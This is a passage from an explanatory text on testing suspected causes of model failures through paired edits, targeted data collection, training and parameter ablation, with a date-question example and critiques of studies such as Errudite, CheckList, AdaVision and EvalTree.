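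Persistent failure isn't evidence for any one of these explanations over the others, and Raynal and colleagues argue that "non-determined" is then a legitimate finding. They suggest looking for an observation that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. If the failures remain after experts verify the labels and someone supplies the missing context, but disappear in a model with a richer representation of the inputs, the original representation becomes the most likely cause.

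## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

A developer who suspects that a model fails on certain questions because they contain dates can rewrite each question without its date, leave the rest unchanged and ask the model again. The two versions have the same author, topic and other steps, so none of these can explain a difference in the results. Sorting existing results by whether the question contains a date can't rule out these explanations, because it compares different questions, which may also differ in other ways.

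If mᵢ(date) is the model's score on question i and mᵢ(no date) is its score on the edited version, the average effect of the edit on n questions is

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [mᵢ(no date) − mᵢ(date)].

This formula doesn't require a list of confounders, unlike the one for estimating an effect from existing data. Its weakness is that the edit may change more than the date.

*VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven machine learning engineers at a technology company, who seldom checked a suspected cause before changing the model or the data. One of them had worked on a food detector that did badly on some photographs of burgers. Those photographs all showed other dishes too, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither were to blame. The engineer could have tested this easily by photographing the same burger alone, with fries and with bread.

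### Paired edits to a date question

Suppose the model gets this invented question wrong: "A ferry pass is valid from 27 February to 3 March 2027, counting both days. For how many days is it valid?" The right answer is 5. Dates of any kind might confuse the model, or it might get the length of February wrong. It might forget to count both end days, a mistake it could also make on questions without dates. The answer key might also be wrong.

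Three edited versions, all with the answer 5, help to separate these explanations. One changes "ferry" to "museum", one runs from 10 to 14 March, and one runs from day 58 to day 62 of the year. If only one cause is at work and somebody works out the answers afresh, the predictions are:

| Suspected cause | Museum pass | 10 to 14 March | Day 58 to day 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of any kind | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
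| Length of February | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Counting both end days | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error in the answer key | Right | Right | Right |

If the model fails on every version except the one with day numbers, the developer can conclude that dates cause the failure, and could try converting them before the model reads the question. If it fails only when the pass runs from one month into the next, the calendar is the likely problem. Adding "February has 28 days in 2027" to the original question would show whether the model lacks the fact or can't use it. If it fails on all three versions, the failure doesn't depend on dates. If it gets all three right, the developer should check the answer key and ask the original question several more times, since the first answer may have been a chance error.

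Raynal and colleagues call a test weak if all the remaining explanations predict essentially the same result. They say analysts should record such a result as uninformative rather than as support. Asking only the museum question would be a weak test of the first three explanations, because all three predict a wrong answer.

One question can't establish a pattern, so the developer should edit all the date questions, including the ones the model got right. Suppose there are 100 and the model originally got 50 right:

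| Edit | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the dates with day numbers | 28 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 74% |
| Change an irrelevant word | 7 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 51% |

Removing the dates changed the result on 32 questions, 28 of them for the better. If the edit made no difference, the chance of 28 or more improvements would be about one in 100,000. The irrelevant edit, which serves as a control, "repaired" 14% of the failures because a model's answers vary a little with any change of wording. Someone who edited only the failures would have mistaken these repairs for a real effect. If the model scores 80% on questions without dates, as in the earlier example, dates explain about 24 points of the 30-point gap. The other 6 points come from something the edit left in place.

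An edit can change the right answer without the developer noticing. Moving the ferry pass to 2028, a leap year, makes the answer 6. A date written as 3/4/2027 means 3 April to a British reader and 4 March to an American one. A developer who keeps the old answer key will then mark correct answers as wrong.

Edits can also change a question's difficulty. The day-number version requires no knowledge of month lengths, so it can test whether dates cause failures by any route, but it can't show that the model has trouble reading dates. The 10 to 14 March version tests that better. The phrase "day 58 of the year" is also odd, so it might cause errors of its own and hide part of the effect. One check is to run the edit in reverse, by putting dates into questions about page numbers. If adding dates lowers accuracy about as much as removing them raises it, the odd phrase probably isn't distorting the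 result much.

### From Errudite to newer editing tests

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) built a tool that applies one edit by rule to a whole group of examples. They tried it on BiDAF, an older model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Four of the ten specialists in their user study suspected that BiDAF identified the type of answer needed, but that other phrases of that type led it to choose wrongly. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it chose John Debney, who had arranged the music in 1996, instead of Murray Gold.

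Sorting the results gave this theory little support. When the answer was a name, date, number or similar item, BiDAF was exactly right 80% of the time, and when the passage also contained other items of the same type, it was right 79% of the time. The researchers then took the 192 cases where it had chosen a wrong item of the right type, replaced that item with a # sign, and ran the model again. It switched to the right answer in 91 cases and to a different wrong answer in 56, almost always another item of the same type. In the other 45, it chose the # sign.

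Wu and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the distractor was causing the mistake in the 91 cases. But deleting a model's first choice also makes it guess again, and the second guess will sometimes be right whatever caused the first error. A good control would be to replace John Debney with another person's name. If BiDAF changed its answer to Murray Gold as often as it did after the deletion, the presence of a distractor couldn't be the explanation.

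A group of inputs needs an exact definition before anyone edits the inputs in it. When specialists tried to recreate one error group from an earlier paper, their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. A group such as "questions with dates" could vary in the same way, depending on whether it includes "last Tuesday" or "in the 1990s".

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a year later, turned such edits into a routine. The user lists the abilities a language model should have and writes tests for each one. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types, which for dates might look like this:

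- **Minimum functionality test:** ask many simple questions, such as how many days there are from 3 May to 9 May.
- **Invariance test:** change "3 March 2027" to "March 3, 2027". The answer should stay the same.
- **Directional expectation test:** move the end of the ferry pass one day later. The answer should go up by one.

The simple questions measure how often the model fails, while the other two types compare its answers to an input and an edited version of it, which gives evidence about what affects those answers. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also found new bugs with it, although they had already tested the model extensively.

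Newer studies make harder edits. Much earlier work of this kind used short texts, but *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) edits nearly 150 full research papers and examines the reviews that AI systems write. As the title indicates, the systems failed to detect the faults.

*EDIT* (2026) studies language models that mark students' answers, and it includes a control that Errudite's test lacked. When a model gives a wrong mark, the method selects the step in the model's reasoning that seems responsible, rewrites it and lets the model continue from there four times. At least one continuation reached the correct mark in 33.5% of biology cases and 22.0% of history cases. Rewriting a random step at a similar position instead gave 30.0% and 16.6%. Most of these repairs would therefore probably have happened whichever step the method picked, and the evidence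 that it finds the real cause rests on differences of 3.5 and 5.4 percentage points.

### Collecting new examples from a description

A developer can also collect new questions that contain a date instead of editing old ones. If the model fails on half of 200 new date questions, the problem is probably not limited to one benchmark. But if the old date questions were unusually hard, the new ones may be too, because they also contain whatever else usually accompanies dates. This test can therefore show that the model often fails on questions with dates, but not that the dates cause the failures.

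*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a program that helps people search for failures in vision models. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the program finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. The user marks a few of the tested vision model's answers as right or wrong, and the next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures. A language model suggests further descriptions.

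Forty people with graduate-level training tested image models for 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and for the same time with a plain search tool. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. For example, they found that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and that the image classifier ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen worktop.

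Gao and colleagues then checked whether the descriptions predicted failure. For each one, they searched for pictures using the words alone, left out any that the AdaVision users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. The average failure rates were:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with two ways of writing captions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
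| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision searches did not use ResNet-50, so its high failure rate is good evidence that the descriptions pick out difficult pictures. The comparison somewhat favors AdaVision, since a person had refined its descriptions and the researchers kept the five per object with the most failures. Still, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched one of Domino's captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". Gao and colleagues suggest that a caption can describe a group of failures well but leave out what caused them.

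Even if the system often fails on new pictures of bananas on kitchen worktops, something other than the worktop may be the cause. These bananas may be smaller in the picture than other bananas, or lie among more objects. To test the worktop itself, one would photograph the same banana from the same distance on a worktop and on a garden table.

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) describes a method that does something similar for language models without a person in the loop. The method starts with an existing benchmark and a written description of the subject. A second language model, the profiler, reads questions the tested model got right and wrong, often with the tested model's reasoning, and writes new questions intended to make that model fail. The method then discards the questions that the tested model answers correctly,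 checks the rest for variety, and groups them under plain-language descriptions called tasks.

The method produced hundreds of these descriptions. o3-mini had particular trouble with legal questions that relied heavily on hypotheticals. It was also prone to false answers when the prompt repeated an untrue statement. For forecasting, the researchers tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another, because this can be checked before the events happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overstated the connection between progress in quantum computing and the arrival of human-level AI. The choice of profiler made a big difference. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

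The filter keeps only questions the tested model got wrong, so the model's accuracy on the final set is zero by design, and the results are hard to interpret as failure rates. If a profiler wrote 1,000 date questions and the model got 50 wrong through scattered slips, the filter would keep those 50, and the summary might list dates as a weakness even though the model answered 95% of the date questions correctly. Checking accuracy on held-out, unfiltered questions would avoid this.

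Brown and colleagues gave the questions to models that hadn't been used to choose them. Questions written to make strong models fail were generally hard for weaker ones too, which shows that the failures weren't just chance errors by one model. But several models would also fail a question that has a wrong answer key or is so contrived that nobody would ask it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the sets are small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks. Getting about 50 usable questions takes roughly a million tokens of input.

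Some of the descriptions suggest a paired test. For instance, to find out whether repetition misleads o3-mini, one could state the same falsehood once in one prompt and three times in another, then compare the answers.

### Training on the suspected weakness

A third kind of experiment changes the model. Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's weakness profiles could guide the choice of training data. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which got 48.7% of the 1,000 MATH test questions right. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions and solutions for each training strategy. Its instructions named mathematical reasoning in general for the generic strategy, and one of nine weaknesses, drawn at random for each question, for the EvalTree strategy.

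Training on EvalTree's questions raised accuracy by 3.7 points to 52.4%, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. According to Zeng and colleagues, this was 2.5 times the gain from the generic questions, which implies that the generic questions added about 1.5 points. These gains correspond to roughly 37 and 15 more correct answers on the test. The standard error across the five runs was 0.28 points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. However, every model was tested on the same questions, so the standard error doesn't account for chance in which questions were in the test.

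The experiment was well controlled in several respects. All the strategies used the same number of questions, the same model to write them and the same training settings. The rival methods TextDiff and QualEval also supplied nine weaknesses each, but EvalTree's data led to higher accuracy, so giving the question writer specific topics isn't enough to explain the result. On DS-1000, a test of data science programming, training on EvalTree's data raised a different model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%.

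Zeng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gains came in the nine weak skills. They also didn't train a model on its strongest skills for comparison. If that had helped as much, the benefit would have come from something other than fixing weaknesses. A second version of EvalTree, with a different clustering algorithm, reached 52.9% on MATH, so the gain there doesn't seem to depend on the exact tree. That version reached only 33.4% on DS-1000.

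Gao and colleagues measured the targeted groups directly. They trained ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures that fitted the AdaVision descriptions, and a second copy on 600 generic pictures of the same objects:

| Training | New pictures from the failing groups | 19 control groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 91.3% |
| Generic pictures | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Pictures from the failing groups | 91.2% | 91.9% |

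In the generic arm, ordinary pictures of the same objects produced 9.9 points of the 18.6-point improvement, so the targeted pictures can't be credited with all of it. A model could also improve on bananas in kitchens by never answering "microwave", so the control groups included real microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on the control groups didn't fall.

For dates, the equivalent of the generic pictures would be a set of training questions that matched the date questions in everything but the dates. Suppose training on date questions raises accuracy on new date questions from 50% to 62%, and training on the matched set raises it to 60%. Ten of the 12 points then come from general practice, perhaps in setting out the steps or giving the answer in the expected form.

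Even if only date questions produced a large gain, that wouldn't prove that missing data caused the weakness. The model may have seen millions of dates in its original training and still handle them badly because of how it splits them into tokens. The new examples might teach it to list the days one by one, which would avoid the problem without revealing its cause. A developer could test the missing-data explanation by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, on data that differed only in how many date questions it included. That is expensive for a large model, and a developer who just wants the failures to stop may not need to know the cause.

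### Disabling part of the model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) intervene in the model to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on. They damage one ability at a time and measure how far the score falls. One of their ten abilities is temporal reasoning, which covers the order and duration of events, often with dates.

For each ability, a language model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In a check of a sample, ten experts matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. The researchers then estimate how much each of the model's parameters matters for those questions:

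importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|.

Here θ is the parameter and L is the loss on the questions, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if θ became zero. They set the top 1.024% of parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero and run the benchmark again. If P is the original score, P₀ is the score after the damage, and c is the score from guessing, the *ability impact score* is

(P − P₀) / (P − c).

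On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 65% to 55% loses 10 of the 40 points above chance, or 0.25. For Llama 3.1 8B, performance on LogiQA, a test of logic, depended most on temporal reasoning and common sense, and only modestly on deductive reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, removing temporal reasoning raised accuracy by a point or two. Kim and colleagues attribute this to misleading cues that the model picks up through that ability, though a change that small may be noise.

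This works well only if the damage removes the named ability and little else. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, disabling quantitative reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy only from 77.3% to 74.2%, while disabling recall of details from a passage lowered it to 73.5%. School mathematics should depend more than that on handling numbers, so much of the ability probably survived. Choosing parameters from the whole network, including the attention layers, lowered accuracy to 9.0% but also made the model's text repetitive and incoherent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen parameters would show how much of a fall in accuracy comes from damage in general.

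They also compared the profiles of three models and found an average similarity of 0.64, which they take as broad agreement. Under their formula, two profiles of random numbers would typically score around 0.8, so 0.64 doesn't support that interpretation.

The method is also less informative when the model is already weak at the ability being tested. If a model handles dates badly, disabling its parameters for temporal reasoning may barely change its score, and a benchmark full of dates could appear not to need temporal reasoning. The method is better suited to a model that usually gets the ferry question right. A developer could disable the same parameters in that model and then ask both versions of the question. If accuracy fell only on the dated version, that would link the parameters to handling dates. An equal fall on the day-number version would mean that the damage had affected more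 than date handling.
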